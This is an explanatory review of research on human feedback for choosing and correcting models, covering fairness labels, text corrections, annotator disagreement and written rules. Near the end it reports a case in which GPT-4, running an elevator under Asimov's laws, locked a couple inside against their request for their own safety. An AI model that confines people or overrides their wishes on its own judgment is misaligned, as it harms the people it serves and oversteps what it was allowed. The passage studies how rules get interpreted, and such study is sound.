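Taka and colleagues tested feedback on individual decisions in two studies, with 58 and 66 members of the public. Participants had 20 minutes to examine a model's loan decisions, mark unfair ones and change how much weight the model gave to each feature. In the second study, they could see how their feedback affected accuracy and two group measures.

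The researchers then combined everyone's feedback into one model per study. The table shows the results of reversing each decision marked unfair, adding it to the training data and retraining the model. The parity ratio is the lowest group approval rate divided by the highest, so 1 means equal rates. The odds difference is the average of the gaps in true-positive and false-positive rates, so 0 is best.

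| Measure | Study 1: before and after | Study 2: before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 66.6%, 65.0% | 69.9%, 69.2% |
| Parity ratio, gender | 0.76, 0.77 | 0.85, 0.83 |
| Parity ratio, marital status | 0.65, 0.68 | 0.71, 0.75 |
| Parity ratio, age | 0.46, 0.47 | 0.68, 0.63 |
| Odds difference, gender | 0.15, 0.14 | 0.14, 0.16 |
| Odds difference, marital status | 0.27, 0.24 | 0.24, 0.23 |
| Odds difference, age | 0.43, 0.43 | 0.34, 0.39 |

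Accuracy fell in every combined model, including those that used the feedback in other ways. The group fairness measures mostly improved in the first study. In the second, they got worse for gender and age, even though participants could see both attributes. Adding the participants' feature weights made these results worse still, reducing the parity ratio for age to 0.53. Separate models for each participant did somewhat better, and their odds difference for age improved on average.

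Many of these changes are small, and Hays and colleagues found that retraining alone can shift group gaps by several percent. The set-up also limited the quality of the feedback. Everyone saw the applications in the same order, so many participants assessed the same ones, and some complained of too much information and too little time.

Participants may also have had goals other than the ones the researchers measured. Before the second study, 31 of the 66 chose a definition of fairness under which people get the same treatment whether or not they belong to a legally protected group. Only 9 chose similar treatment for similar people. In the first study, more participants changed the weight of car ownership, usually reducing it, than changed the weight of gender.

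When testing a stated specification, it matters whether participants were judging fairness or the correctness of decisions, although Taka and colleagues conclude that the distinction isn't very helpful. If someone marks a refusal as unfair because the applicant has a steady job, the label is evidence about creditworthiness, and training on it may not reduce any gap between groups.

### Completing a requirement or replacing it

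Feedback makes a requirement more precise when it settles something the wording left open. For example, a moderation policy might require equal treatment of comments that differ only in the group they mention. People can judge whether two particular comments also differ in some other way. Dorner and colleagues found that workers often accepted different treatment when "You boys" became "You Hindus" in a remark about fishing trips, because the second version can sound mocking. This is a plausible reading of the policy, and the policy's writers can accept or reject it.

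The same answers can also replace the requirement. If most workers consider a slur against some group acceptable, a classifier might pass a test based on their majority vote while violating the policy meant to protect that group. Jung and colleagues let people's answers modify standard group measures, which they call "correcting" them. That may be reasonable when the measure is a rough stand-in for what people want, but not when it expresses a legal duty.

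The rule for combining people's answers can change the requirement. Dorner and colleagues used a majority vote, but they suggest that some applications might require equal treatment whenever at least one participant asks for it. If two of five people want equal treatment for a pair, only the second rule creates a constraint.

They also warn against using their crowd labels directly to evaluate fairness in high-stakes applications. Participants often disagreed, all lived in the United States, and were neither direct stakeholders nor experts in discrimination law or hate speech. The researchers recommend adding judgments from stakeholders and experts for each application and periodically checking whether the labels are still valid. Their pairs also cover a fixed list of groups, so a classifier that passes a test on these pairs could still treat other groups unequally.

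A developer can reduce the risk that people's answers replace the requirement by deciding in advance which term they will define, how to combine them and which limits they cannot change. In the moderation example, the answers could define which comments are similar, while a separate limit on the error-rate gap between groups stays in force. If the answers conflict with that limit, the people responsible for the policy, not the training procedure, should decide whether to revise the limit.

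## Is it cheaper to correct a model's reasons than to label examples?

Someone who notices that a bird classifier relies on the background can label more photographs or tell the developer that the classifier should ignore the background. Writing that correction takes a few minutes, much less than labelling hundreds of examples. But a developer who already has several candidate models needs only a few labels to choose between them, and those can take even less time. Auditing the model afterwards will probably take longer than giving either kind of feedback.

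### Feedback on an example and feedback on a rule

*Perspectives on Incorporating Expert Feedback into Model Updates* (Chen, Bhatt and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes two levels of feedback. Observation-level feedback is about particular data points, as when a radiologist labels an X-ray. Domain-level feedback is about a general feature or rule, as when the radiologist describes which region of an X-ray matters.

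A developer can use either kind to change the training data, the loss function or the range of models that training can produce. For example, an official might expect a project in a more populous area to be more likely to get funding. The developer could add or remove examples to reflect this, penalise a model that violates it, or allow only models that obey it. Chen and colleagues found that researchers rarely ask people without technical training for rules like this, perhaps because those people find it hard to state the rules in a form that a training algorithm can use.

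A rule can change many predictions at once because it applies to every input that has the feature. When a developer trains a single model on thousands of photographs, one extra label on a cow in the desert has little influence, whereas an instruction to ignore the background affects every photograph. This advantage mostly disappears once the developer has trained several equally accurate models that rely on different features. A single label on a cow in the desert can then eliminate the model that classifies by background, which also changes the output for every other cow on sand.

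### Looking at the part of the image each model uses

In the DivDis paper, Lee and colleagues suggest that a person could choose between heads by looking at which part of an image each one uses. Grad-CAM, a method from 2017, displays this as a heat map. An image network detects many small visual patterns and records how strongly each one appears at each position. Grad-CAM calculates how much a head's score for "cow" would rise if a pattern became stronger, then adds up the patterns at each position with those weights:

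$$\text{heat}(u,v) = \max\Big(0,\ \sum_k \alpha_k A_k(u,v)\Big)$$

Here $A_k(u,v)$ is the strength of pattern $k$ at position $(u,v)$, and $\alpha_k$ is the average effect of that pattern on the score. The heatmap highlights the ground if a head's "cow" score depends on grass texture, and the animal if it depends on horns and hide. The person keeps the head whose heatmap highlights the animal.

This works even on the training photographs, where labels cannot distinguish the heads. The developer still needs a pool of target examples to train the heads, but none of them need labels. Lee and colleagues add that a program could make the comparison for images that already have object outlines, as many in ImageNet do.

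Heat maps are less useful when the right feature and the misleading one are in the same place. A digit's colour and shape occupy the same pixels, so the maps for a colour classifier and a shape classifier could look very similar. The DivDis experiments used labels to choose heads by default, so they don't show how reliably people would choose from heat maps.

### Naming the mistake in a few words

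*Clarify* (Lee, Lam and colleagues, 2024) introduces a four-step web tool that lets people describe a classifier's mistake in a short phrase.

1. The tool shows labelled validation images from one class, with those the classifier got right on the left and those it got wrong on the right.
2. The user looks for a difference and completes a sentence about what the images that the AI often gets wrong have in them. For a classifier that misses waterbirds on land, the user might type "trees".
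3. CLIP, a model that represents images and text as comparable lists of numbers, scores how well the phrase matches each image. The tool counts images above a threshold as containing trees and displays the split.
4. The tool gives the phrase a score from 0 to 1 for how well this split separates right predictions from wrong ones. The user can then try other words.

The phrase next divides the training images of that class into two subsets, $D_{>}$ for those above the threshold and $D_{\le}$ for the rest. Training minimises the larger of the two average losses:

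$$\max\big(\mathcal{L}(f, D_{>}),\ \mathcal{L}(f, D_{\le})\big)$$

Suppose 95 waterbirds without trees have an average loss of 0.1 and 5 with trees have an average loss of 2.0. The average over all 100 is about 0.2, so the classifier can do badly on the five and still have a low overall loss. The maximum of the two group averages is 2.0, so minimizing it concentrates training on the five until their loss is no longer the larger. In effect, the phrase gives more weight to the images that break the misleading pattern.

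The training data therefore have to contain such images. If every cow is on grass, which is the case DivDis was designed for, a text correction of this kind can't do much because there are no exceptions to give more weight to.

Lee, Lam and colleagues tested the tool with 26 people recruited online, who had some programming experience but not necessarily any knowledge of machine learning. Participants spent an average of 2.7 minutes on each dataset. The table shows accuracy on Waterbirds (the original version, with exceptions) and on CelebA, where the task was to recognise blond hair.

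| Training method | Waterbirds: worst group, average | CelebA: worst group, average |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 63.4%, 96.0% | 31.1%, 95.4% |
| Ordinary, with the classes balanced | 48.6%, 95.2% | 65.8%, 93.4% |
| Clarify, mean over participants | 69.8%, 84.1% | 83.7%, 93.2% |
| Group DRO, which needs a group label for every training image | 81.3%, 88.1% | 89.2%, 91.8% |

The CelebA result is impressive for a few minutes' work, although balancing the two classes gave much of the same improvement without using any phrases. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy rose by only 6.4 points, while average accuracy fell by almost 12. When the starting network was a larger version of CLIP, ordinary training already reached 79.5% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, and phrases written by the researchers raised this to just 81.8%.

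These figures also come from each participant's best phrase, the one that led to the highest worst-group accuracy. A developer without group labels could not choose phrases that way. The results varied between participants, with a standard deviation of 9.0 points on Waterbirds, so some participants' best phrases probably did no better than ordinary training.

The researchers then used the tool themselves on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. They narrowed these down to 100 using automatic image captions and found 31 misleading features. For instance, the classifier recognised sliding doors inside buildings but missed those on cars. Retraining with the 31 phrases raised average accuracy on the difficult images from 21.1% to 28.7%, while overall accuracy fell by 0.2 points. The researchers measured the improvement on the same validation images they had used to write the phrases, which may make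 it look slightly larger than it is.

A fully automatic method, Bias-to-Text, did worse, so the few minutes of human attention did help. Its top keyword for the bighorn sheep class was "goat", which describes the animal rather than a misleading feature. Retraining the classifier with the automatic keywords reduced its accuracy from 45.2% to 44.3% on the images those keywords picked out.

### Asking for demonstrations about one feature

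Robots can learn a task from people who guide the arm through it, and these demonstrations can also leave the right behaviour open. Suppose someone shows a robot how to carry a cup of coffee and passes a laptop at a different distance each time. The person may not care about the laptop, or may have been concentrating on keeping the cup upright. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, express this with a model of how likely a person is to demonstrate a movement $\tau$:

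$$P(\tau) \propto \exp\Big(\sum_i \beta_i\, \theta_i\, \phi_i(\tau)\Big)$$

Here $\phi_i(\tau)$ measures feature $i$, such as distance from the laptop, $\theta_i$ is how much the person cares about it, and $\beta_i$ is how carefully they attended to it while demonstrating. If $\beta_i$ is zero, the term vanishes whatever $\theta_i$ is, so the demonstrations don't show how much the person cares about that feature.

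The method measures how much each feature varies across the demonstrations, then compares this with simulated demonstrations made with and without attention to that feature to infer which features the person most likely neglected. A language model removes features irrelevant to the task, such as the distance to an apple. The robot then names the feature it is uncertain about and asks for new demonstrations that focus on it. In learning from these, the method gives the named feature a high $\beta$ and the others a low one. It does the reverse for the original demonstrations.

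In a study with 12 participants and a real robot arm, naming the feature improved the learned behaviour by 0.021 on a scale from 0 to 1. Asking for demonstrations without guidance worsened it by 0.018, and showing participants the robot's current behaviour first worsened it by 0.016. However, most of the benefit came from the weighting. When Merker and colleagues applied the same weighting to all three kinds of request, the differences were no longer statistically significant. Naming the feature helped mainly because the developer then knew what people had been attending to.

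Naming a feature did not save effort on each demonstration. People took about 17 seconds with or without a named feature and rated the workload similarly. The researchers expect targeted requests to reduce the number of demonstrations needed, but everyone in the study gave the same number, so it did not test this.

### Stating the direction of an effect

Doctors can't label disputed patients, because they can't know from a new patient's record whether the patient will be alive in ten years. But they can state general rules, such as the one about cancer stage in the prostate cancer study. For that study, Vallon and colleagues surveyed five clinicians about how an increase in each feature should affect survival. They kept the features on which a majority agreed, discussed these with their main clinical collaborator, and ended up with nine, including age, cancer stage and the result of a common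 blood test.

The tree-based model had an AUC of 0.77 both with and without constraints that stopped predicted survival from rising as any of the nine variables increased. The constraints improved performance when the model was trained on only 100 or 200 patients.

Reversing the rules, so that survival could never fall as the cancer became more advanced, made the model worse at every size of training set. A drop in accuracy can therefore be a sign that a rule is wrong. But accuracy won't drop if the data contain no evidence about what the rule covers, which is when the developer depends on the rule most.

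The same study tested whether clinicians could pick the better model by comparing explanations of individual predictions. Six clinicians each looked at 36 patients. For each patient, they saw two bar charts, one per model, of the five features that had most affected the prediction, and chose the chart that seemed to show the better prediction. They chose the constrained model 47.7% of the time, no better than chance. They chose it more often when the two explanations differed more, which Vallon and colleagues see as evidence that the approach could work. But it can't yet be called a practical way to choose a model, because the researchers had selected the models for their large differences.

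Asking experts about general rules worked better than asking them to compare explanations. A short survey produced constraints that fixed the model's behaviour, while 216 comparisons did not identify the model that obeyed those rules. This is understandable, because a chart for one patient does not show what the model would predict if the cancer were more advanced.

### What each kind of feedback costs

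Besides paying for the human answers, the developer may have to pay to train alternative models, collect a target pool and label an audit sample.

| Feedback | Human time | Who can give it | Training | Extra data before the audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels on disputed examples | 2.6 to 6.1 seconds per label for simple characters | Anyone who can recognise the right answer | About twice the time and memory per step with DivDis | Unlabelled target pool |
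| Heat maps | No figure | Anyone who knows which region should matter | As for DivDis | Unlabelled target pool |
| Short text | 2.7 minutes per dataset | Lay people, for visible mistakes | Only the last layer of one network | Labelled validation images that include the mistakes |
| Robot demonstrations | About 17 seconds each | Someone who can guide the arm | Learning the robot's objective again | Simulated demonstrations for comparison |
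| Direction of an effect | No figure; a survey and follow-up discussions | Specialists | One constrained model | None |

The times per label come from a study by Chang and colleagues, which Lee, Lam and colleagues cite. Annotators took 4.4 minutes to label 100 handwritten digits carefully and 10.2 minutes for 100 handwritten Japanese characters. At an assumed wage of $15 an hour, a small budget looks like this:

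| Task | Minutes | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 16 labels, the usual number for DivDis | 0.7 to 1.6 | $0.18 to $0.41 |
| One text correction | 2.7 | $0.68 |
| 128 labels | 5.6 to 13.1 | $1.41 to $3.26 |
| An audit with 1,000 labels | 44 to 102 | $11.00 to $25.50 |

One text correction takes as long as labelling 26 to 61 examples. That is less time than labelling 128 examples for fine-tuning, but more than labelling the 16 that DivDis uses to choose between two heads. Once the audit is included, the correction and the 16 labels each take 45 minutes or more, and they differ by at most two minutes. Harder judgments cost more. Dorner and colleagues paid 7.5 cents per answer for judgments about pairs of comments. At that rate, 1,000 answers would cost about $75, and specialists would charge far more.

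The other requirements are harder to quantify and will often determine which method a developer chooses. Text correction doesn't need alternative models, so it suits a developer with one large model that is expensive to retrain. But the tool has to show people the model's mistakes, and if the developer has no labelled images that include them, labelling 1,000 would take as long as the audit. DivDis can use unlabelled images, but a hospital or a bank may find it slow or legally difficult to collect a suitable pool. When the feedback comes from specialists, their time is the scarce resource. Vallon and colleagues say they studied only one disease partly because collecting reliable clinical knowledge takes so much effort.

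### How corrections fail

A person can only correct a mistake that they notice. Some participants in the Clarify study noticed only very obvious differences, such as a large object in the image, and others wrote phrases that were too general or just described the class. Labelling disputed examples avoids this problem, because a person can label a picture of a cow in a desert without knowing that any model relies on sand.

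The words also have to correspond to something the system can recognise. Chelsea Finn, who worked on both DivDis and Clarify, points out in *Community Perspective*, an interview published by the research funding programme AI2050, that an instruction to ignore trees is useless unless the model connects the word with trees in images. CLIP has seen few specialised medical images, so a radiologist's phrase might split X-rays almost at random. The tool displays the split, however, which gives the radiologist a chance to notice the problem.

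People can misunderstand the request as well. When the robot said it was uncertain about the distance to the laptop, some participants demonstrated a safe working distance and moved closer than they had before, while others kept as far away as possible. The distances varied roughly twice as much as in unguided demonstrations, and averaging the two groups would give a distance that neither intended.

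Finally, a correction usually specifies what the model should ignore but not what it should use instead. Finn warns that a model told to ignore trees may develop a new misconception, such as relying on water. To check whether the correction helped, a developer can label a few examples for which the models from before and after it give different predictions.

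## How reliable are the answers, and whose answers are they?

An example is most useful for choosing between models when the models disagree about it but people agree. When people disagree too, the choice of model may depend on who answered, how the developer worded the question, or even the day they were asked. Asking more people corrects careless mistakes, but it can't settle a disagreement about values or remove a mistake that most people make.

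### How often models disagree while people agree

Singh and Pakrashi counted such examples in two sets of test images. FER+ contains 3,572 small grey photographs of faces, for which up to ten people each chose one of eight emotions. CIFAR-10H contains 10,000 small colour photographs of animals and vehicles, with labels from 51 people. For each task, they fine-tuned eight pretrained networks of different sizes. For every image, they recorded whether all the people gave the same label and whether all the networks did.

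| | FER+ | CIFAR-10H |
|---|---|---|
| People agree, networks agree | 22.8% | 33.1% |
| People agree, networks disagree | 5.2% | 2.6% |
| People disagree, networks agree | 33.5% | 50.4% |
| People disagree, networks disagree | 38.5% | 13.9% |

Among the images on which the networks disagreed, people were unanimous on only 186 faces (12%) and 255 of the other photographs (15%). To find 16 of these ideal questions, the usual number of labels for DivDis, a developer would need several people to label each of roughly 130 disputed faces or 100 other disputed photographs.

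The networks were also about three times as likely to disagree on images that divided people as on other images. On CIFAR-10H, they disagreed on 22% of the images that divided people and 7% of the others. On FER+, they disagreed on 54% and 19%. A developer who asks only about examples on which the networks disagree will therefore tend to get more examples that divide people than a random sample would contain.

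Ideal questions may be less rare in practice than these figures suggest, partly because a single dissenting vote counts as human disagreement. If 51 people pressed the wrong key on 2% of clear images, they would be unanimous on $0.98^{51}$, or 36%, of them. The actual share of unanimous images in CIFAR-10H was also 36%, so slips alone could produce that much disagreement. Slips don't explain all of it, because dissenters often confused similar classes such as cat and dog, but most of the contested images had little disagreement. Slips matter less for the faces, because at the same error rate ten people would be unanimous on 82% of clear faces, while the actual share was 28%.

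Singh and Pakrashi also did not train the networks to differ, whereas DivDis and D-BAT do. Networks trained normally on the same images probably disagree mostly about images that are hard to make out, and people disagree about those too. But on Waterbirds, a head that uses the bird and a head that uses the background disagree about every bird on the wrong background, and people should find many of those birds easy to recognise. The share of ideal questions could be much higher there, but the DivDis experiments used existing labels, so they don't show how often people would have agreed.

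Agreement among people also varies a lot between tasks that sound alike, so a developer can't assume that one moderation task will be as clear-cut as another. *Bridging the Gap* (Muscato, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that all annotators agreed on 86% of texts in a public dataset on abuse in conversations with chatbots, 69% in one on hate speech in tweets about Brexit, and 42% in one on offensive language in tweets about Covid-19, the 2020 US election and Black Lives Matter.

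### What wrong answers do to the choice

Suppose one of two models is right on every disputed example and the other is wrong on every one. The developer collects five answers and keeps the model that matches most of them. If each answer is wrong with probability $e$, independently of the others, the developer picks the wrong model whenever at least three answers are wrong:

$$\sum_{k=3}^{5}\binom{5}{k}\, e^k (1-e)^{5-k}$$

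With $e = 0.1$, the three terms are 0.0081, 0.00045 and 0.00001, so the developer picks the wrong model about 0.9% of the time. With $e = 0.4$, this rises to about 32%. The table shows how these chances change with more answers.

| Probability that an answer is wrong | 5 answers | 25 answers | 101 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9% | Below 0.1% | Below 0.1% |
| 40% | 32% | 15% | 2% |
| 60% | 68% | 85% | 98% |

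In the last row, more answers make the choice worse because the error rate is above 50%. This can happen when annotators share a bias. If a photograph shows a blurred animal on sand, most people may guess "camel" because of the sand, and their answers then favour the background classifier. Averaging doesn't cancel these mistakes because they all go in the same direction, so a larger crowd makes a wrong majority more likely.

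Asking about more examples can help if only some of them mislead people. Suppose most people get 20% of the disputed examples wrong. Even with a thousand people per example, about 20% of the majority answers will be wrong, but the developer will still pick the better model if they use enough examples. If people misjudge most of the disputed examples in the same way, the developer can't tell from the answers and would need better evidence, such as a sharper version of the photograph.

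Real models are rarely right on everything. If a model is right on a share $a$ of the disputed examples and there are two possible labels, it matches a person's answer when both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability

$$a(1-e) + (1-a)e = e + (1-2e)\,a$$

An error rate of $e$ therefore shrinks the apparent gap between two models to $1-2e$ times its true size. Lee and colleagues' formula for random labelling divides by the square of the gap, so the number of labels needed grows by a factor of $1/(1-2e)^2$. For two models with a true gap of 0.4, the number rises from 55 without errors to 86 at a 10% error rate and about 1,370 at 40%.

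### People who change their own answers

Some disagreement comes from individuals who answer the same question differently on different days. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people which of two patients should receive the only available kidney. The patients differed in features such as the years of life they would gain and how long they had waited. Participants answered 60 such questions in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six questions appeared in every session, with the order of the patients and features changed to make them harder to recognise.

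The researchers measured stability as the share of times a person gave their more common answer to a question, so 50% is the minimum. In the second, larger study, with data from 52 people, stability was at least 99% on the three questions where nearly everyone agreed and 86% to 88% on the three controversial ones. Individual stability on the controversial questions ranged from 50% to 100%, and only five people never changed their answer to any of the six questions.

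People don't seem to change their answers out of haste. On one controversial question, they took 13.7 seconds on average when they departed from their usual answer and 9.1 seconds when they gave it. Boerstler and colleagues also estimated how much weight each person gave to each feature, and found that answers were less stable when the two patients were nearly equal by those weights. This makes it harder to learn a person's moral rule efficiently, because close cases are the most informative about where the person draws the line.

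Disagreement between people was a bigger problem than inconsistency in each person's answers. On one question, the answers split 53% to 47%, although people gave their own usual answer 86% of the time. Asking each person five times would measure both camps more accurately, but it would not show which one the model should follow.

People look less consistent in a second analysis. The researchers trained a separate model on each session's answers and compared the models' predictions for all possible pairs of patients. On average, two models of the same person agreed on 79.6% of pairs, and models of different people agreed on 73.4%. Some of the difference between sessions is estimation error, since models trained on the answers of a simulated participant with a fixed rule agreed on only 88.6%. Most participants were also outsiders to the decision, and doctors or kidney patients might be more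 consistent.

### Which groups the answers come from

A developer who recruits whoever is available online also chooses whose views count, perhaps without noticing. In *Whose Preferences?*, Lerner, Ash and colleagues (2024) studied this with 1,500 of the comment pairs created by Dorner and colleagues. They chose the pairs that had divided earlier annotators most, so differences between annotators would probably be smaller on ordinary pairs. A thousand people each judged whether 20 pairs needed equal treatment, then guessed what the average American would say.

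The table compares groups' odds of accepting different treatment, meaning the share of answers that accepted it divided by the share that did not. A value below 1 means the group in the first column was more likely to want equal treatment than the group in the second.

| Group | Compared with | Own opinion | Guess at the average American's |
|---|---|---|---|
| No high-school diploma | Bachelor's degree | 0.56 | 0.46 |
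| High-school diploma | Bachelor's degree | 0.79 | 0.72 |
| Independents | Democrats | 0.81 | 0.68 |
| Republicans | Democrats | No clear difference | 1.13 |
| Aged 38 or over | Under 38 | 0.85 | 1.27 |
| White | Non-white | No clear difference | 0.91 |
| Men | Women | No clear difference | No clear difference |

These are moderate differences. If 40% of the answers from people with a bachelor's degree accepted different treatment, odds of 0.79 would correspond to about 35% among people with only a high-school diploma. The age row also shows that the two questions are not interchangeable. Older people were more likely to want equal treatment themselves but less likely to think that the average American wanted it. (The paper's discussion describes the age result for people's own opinions the other way round, but these are the odds it reports.)

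When the vote is close, moderate differences between groups of annotators are enough to change which model wins. Suppose 45% of one group and 58% of another prefer model A's output to model B's. If the second group makes up a fifth of the annotators, A gets about 48% of the votes and loses. If the two groups are equally large, A gets about 52% and wins.

Lerner and colleagues also trained models to predict each group's answers separately. Models trained on answers from different genders, races or age groups differed significantly in accuracy on a shared test set, so the choice of annotators affected the models. But a model trained on one group usually didn't predict that group best. For example, models trained on white annotators' answers predicted non-white annotators' answers with 58.4% accuracy, compared with 55.6% for models trained on non-white annotators' own answers. Guessing would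 give 50%. The experiment is weak evidence of how well a group's values carry over into a model, because the models were weak and were trained on annotators' guesses about the average American. There were too few answers about the annotators' own opinions to use those instead.

### Whether people judge facts or violations

The wording of the question can matter as much as who answers it. If a moderation rule bans comments that contain obscene language, the developer could ask people whether a comment contains such language, or show them the rule and ask whether the comment breaks it. Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) found in *Judging facts, judging norms* that people answer these two questions differently, even though the questions seem equivalent.

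The researchers wrote four simple codes: a dress code, a school meal policy, a rule about dogs in an apartment building, and guidelines for online comments. Each code banned three features, such as high sugar content in a meal. One set of participants saw an image or a text and marked which of the three features were present, without seeing the code. The researchers counted the item as a violation if a participant marked any feature. Other participants read the code and said whether the item violated it. Each code had 2,000 items, and 20 people judged each item in each of the two ways.

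The labels from people who marked features contained more violations than the labels from people who judged violations directly. The average difference was under 8 percentage points for clothing and comments and between 15 and 20 points for meals and dogs. Of the meals that people found hard to classify, 63% got significantly different labels from the two questions.

Counting three answers as one could explain part of this. A person who wrongly marks each of three features 5% of the time will wrongly report at least one of them 14% of the time. But the participants who judged violations also marked the features that justified their judgment, and they marked 11 of the 12 features less often than the first group did. Telling people what the judgment was for, such as deciding whether clothes were suitable for an office, didn't remove the difference. People seem more reluctant to say that something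 is present when saying so means somebody broke a rule.

In all four settings, models trained on the feature labels were more likely than human judges to find violations. The same could happen when choosing between models. If a strict candidate and a lenient one disagree about a meal, a question about sugar will favour the strict one more often than a question about the policy. Balagopalan and colleagues recommend collecting labels in the form in which the model will be used. This makes sense if the model will replace a human judge, but the people who write a rule might want it applied more literally than people tend to apply it. If so, they should say this in the specification.

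### Questions that defeat every model

Methods that look for difficult examples can also waste questions on examples the models cannot get right. In *Mind Your Outliers!*, Karamcheti, Krishna and colleagues (2021) tested eight ways of choosing training examples for networks that answer questions about images. One method uses disagreement between versions of the same network with random parts switched off. Across five networks and four datasets, the methods mostly did no better than random selection and sometimes did worse.

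The cause was that the networks couldn't learn 25% to 30% of the examples. Some required reading text in the image or knowing what a car's emblem stands for. Others were questions about what was on a shelf that held several objects. The methods chose these examples early because the networks were uncertain about them. When the researchers removed the half of the pool that was hardest to learn, the methods needed only a third to a half as many labels as random selection.

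Only some of these questions are unsuitable for people. Anyone who can see the picture clearly can read the first word on a black car, but "What is on the shelf?" has no single right answer. Even the question about the car may be a poor one for choosing between models. If none of the candidates can read, they will guess different words and usually all be wrong, so the correct answer won't help choose between them. If a question has only two possible answers, one candidate will guess correctly and gain an undeserved point.

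Karamcheti and colleagues trained models rather than choosing between finished ones, and they took all their labels from existing datasets. Their results still suggest checking a sample of the disputed examples before paying for labels. If many of the examples need an ability that no candidate has, the developer should set those examples aside and consider whether the candidates are good enough for the task.

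### What to do with contested examples

The simplest remedy is to ask several people about each example. But if a developer only wants to choose between two models, and annotators make independent mistakes, one answer on each of 48 examples is more informative than three answers on each of 16, because each new example provides fresh evidence about the models. Repeated answers are still useful for showing which examples are contested, though a few answers per example do this imperfectly. If 70% of people would give one answer and 30% the other, three people will still be unanimous 37% of the time, and five people 17% of the time. Asking the same person again on another day can show whether their answers are stable, but few studies do it.

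Another option is to let people answer "unclear". Suppose 20% of people can tell what a blurred photograph shows and the other 80% guess between two labels. Half of the guesses are wrong, so the error rate is 40%, and a majority of five forced answers is wrong 32% of the time. If everyone who would have guessed says "unclear" instead, the remaining answers are all correct. All five will say "unclear" about 33% of the time, but the developer then knows the example is unresolved. These figures hold only if people know when they are guessing, and people who share a common bias usually don't. Paid workers might also choose "unclear" to finish sooner.

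Boerstler and colleagues suggest modelling indecision, which a forced choice hides. They point out that someone who is indifferent between two patients may pick a different one each time without having changed their mind. But the choice still matters to the patients, so an "unclear" answer doesn't remove the need for a decision. Dropping all the unclear examples also leaves the chosen model's behaviour on them untested, and in a moderation task the decisions on these examples may be the ones that people appeal.

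When people disagree because their values differ, the developer can decide openly whose votes count. Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022), in *Jury Learning*, built a system that learns from a dataset recording who gave each label and predicts how each of those people would label a new comment. The developer specifies the jury's makeup, for instance six men and six women split evenly between four racial groups. The system repeatedly draws matching people from the dataset, predicts their votes and combines them into a verdict. It can also find the smallest change in the jury's makeup that would reverse the verdict.

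Eighteen moderators of online communities used the system to design juries for detecting toxic comments. The share of non-white members in their juries was 2.9 times that in the dataset, and the share of non-binary members was 31.5 times that in the dataset. This changed the classification of 14% of comments. When predicting individual jurors' labels, the system had an average error about 40% smaller than that of a standard model that makes the same prediction for everyone.

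The jurors never see the comments, and the system can only predict the answers of people who resemble those in the dataset. A 31.5-fold increase means at most about 3% of the original annotators were non-binary, so the predicted votes of a whole group may be based on very few people. A developer choosing between models has far fewer examples to judge and could ask real people instead. Twelve jurors for each of 16 disputed examples would give 192 answers and cost about $14 at the rate Dorner and colleagues paid. Someone still has to choose the jury, and Gordon and colleagues present their system as a way to make that choice visible, without claiming that it makes the choice correct.

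Lerner and colleagues trained one model per demographic group and gave each model an equal vote, so that groups with many annotators did not dominate. The combined vote predicted the answers significantly better than a single model trained on everyone for 9 of 24 combinations of gender, race, age and politics, and was never significantly worse. But it also helped the larger groups. Accuracy rose from 56.5% to 60.5% for non-white annotators and from 63.0% to 68.4% for white annotators, so the gap grew slightly.

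Some contested examples should go back to the people who wrote the specification. Singh and Pakrashi suggest sending images that both people and models disagree on to experts. For a fairness or moderation requirement, the relevant experts are the people who wrote it, because they can explain what they meant or change the wording. They should answer without knowing which candidate model each answer would favour, or they may choose the model they already prefer.

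Authors can be inconsistent as well. Shvets (2026), in *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not*, reports on one expert who divided three Sumerian myths into segments and labelled each segment with one of seven functions, such as "exchange" or "disruption". The expert had designed the labels and repeated the task after gaps of five weeks to ten months. Agreement between the labels from different attempts was only 0.17 to 0.29, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. This is weak evidence about people who write safety or fairness rules, because it comes from one person doing a literary task with categories that had names but no definitions. Still, it suggests that authors should write down the reason for each decision so they can apply it to similar cases.

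The developer can sometimes choose a model before the authors settle every contested example. Suppose two candidates disagree on 48 examples, and people agree about 40 of them. If candidate A is right on 26 of those 40 and B on 14, A leads by 12. Even if the authors decided all eight contested examples in B's favor, A would still lead by four. With the same lead but 20 contested examples, their decisions could change the result, so the developer should wait for them. A rule with several defensible readings may need rewriting first.

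## What happens when the specification is a set of written rules?

Developers of language models often write their requirements as rules in ordinary language, such as "minimise harm". Two models can follow a rule like this and still act differently, because it has more than one reasonable reading. When models respond differently to a request, one of them may be breaking the rules, or the rules may not settle the case. Choosing a different model can fix a violation, but if the rules don't settle the case, someone has to decide what they mean.

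### How written rules shape a model

Constitutional AI, a method from Anthropic, is one well-known way to train a model on written rules. He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025), in *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, describe its two stages. In the first, a model answers risky requests, a copy of the model criticises each answer using a randomly chosen principle, and the original model revises the answer. The developer then trains a new model on the revisions. In the second stage, the new model writes pairs of answers, another model judges which answer in each pair fits a principle better, and the developer trains on those judgments. People write the principles, but a model interprets them in each case.

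To show how much depends on that decision, He and colleagues had GPT-4 operate an elevator under Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics. The first law forbids a robot from injuring people or letting them come to harm through inaction. A passenger had reported a lockdown because of a deadly virus, and a couple who seemed unaware of it asked to go to the lobby. GPT-4 shut the doors and kept them inside for their safety. It later let them out, reasoning that more confinement would do more harm than good. The same law could also justify taking them straight to the lobby, since locking people in an elevator harms them too.

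### Finding requests that divide the models

Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences Among Language Models*, looked for such cases. They drew 150,000 random pairs from a list of 3,307 values that an earlier study had found in real conversations with Anthropic's Claude models, and had three language models write requests that bring the two values in each pair into conflict. In one request, a user who presents to the board in 30 minutes wants a paragraph promising that a move to the cloud will halve IT costs, with no caveats. The models also wrote versions of each request that leaned towards one value or the other. After removing refusals and incomplete texts, the researchers had more than 410,000 requests.

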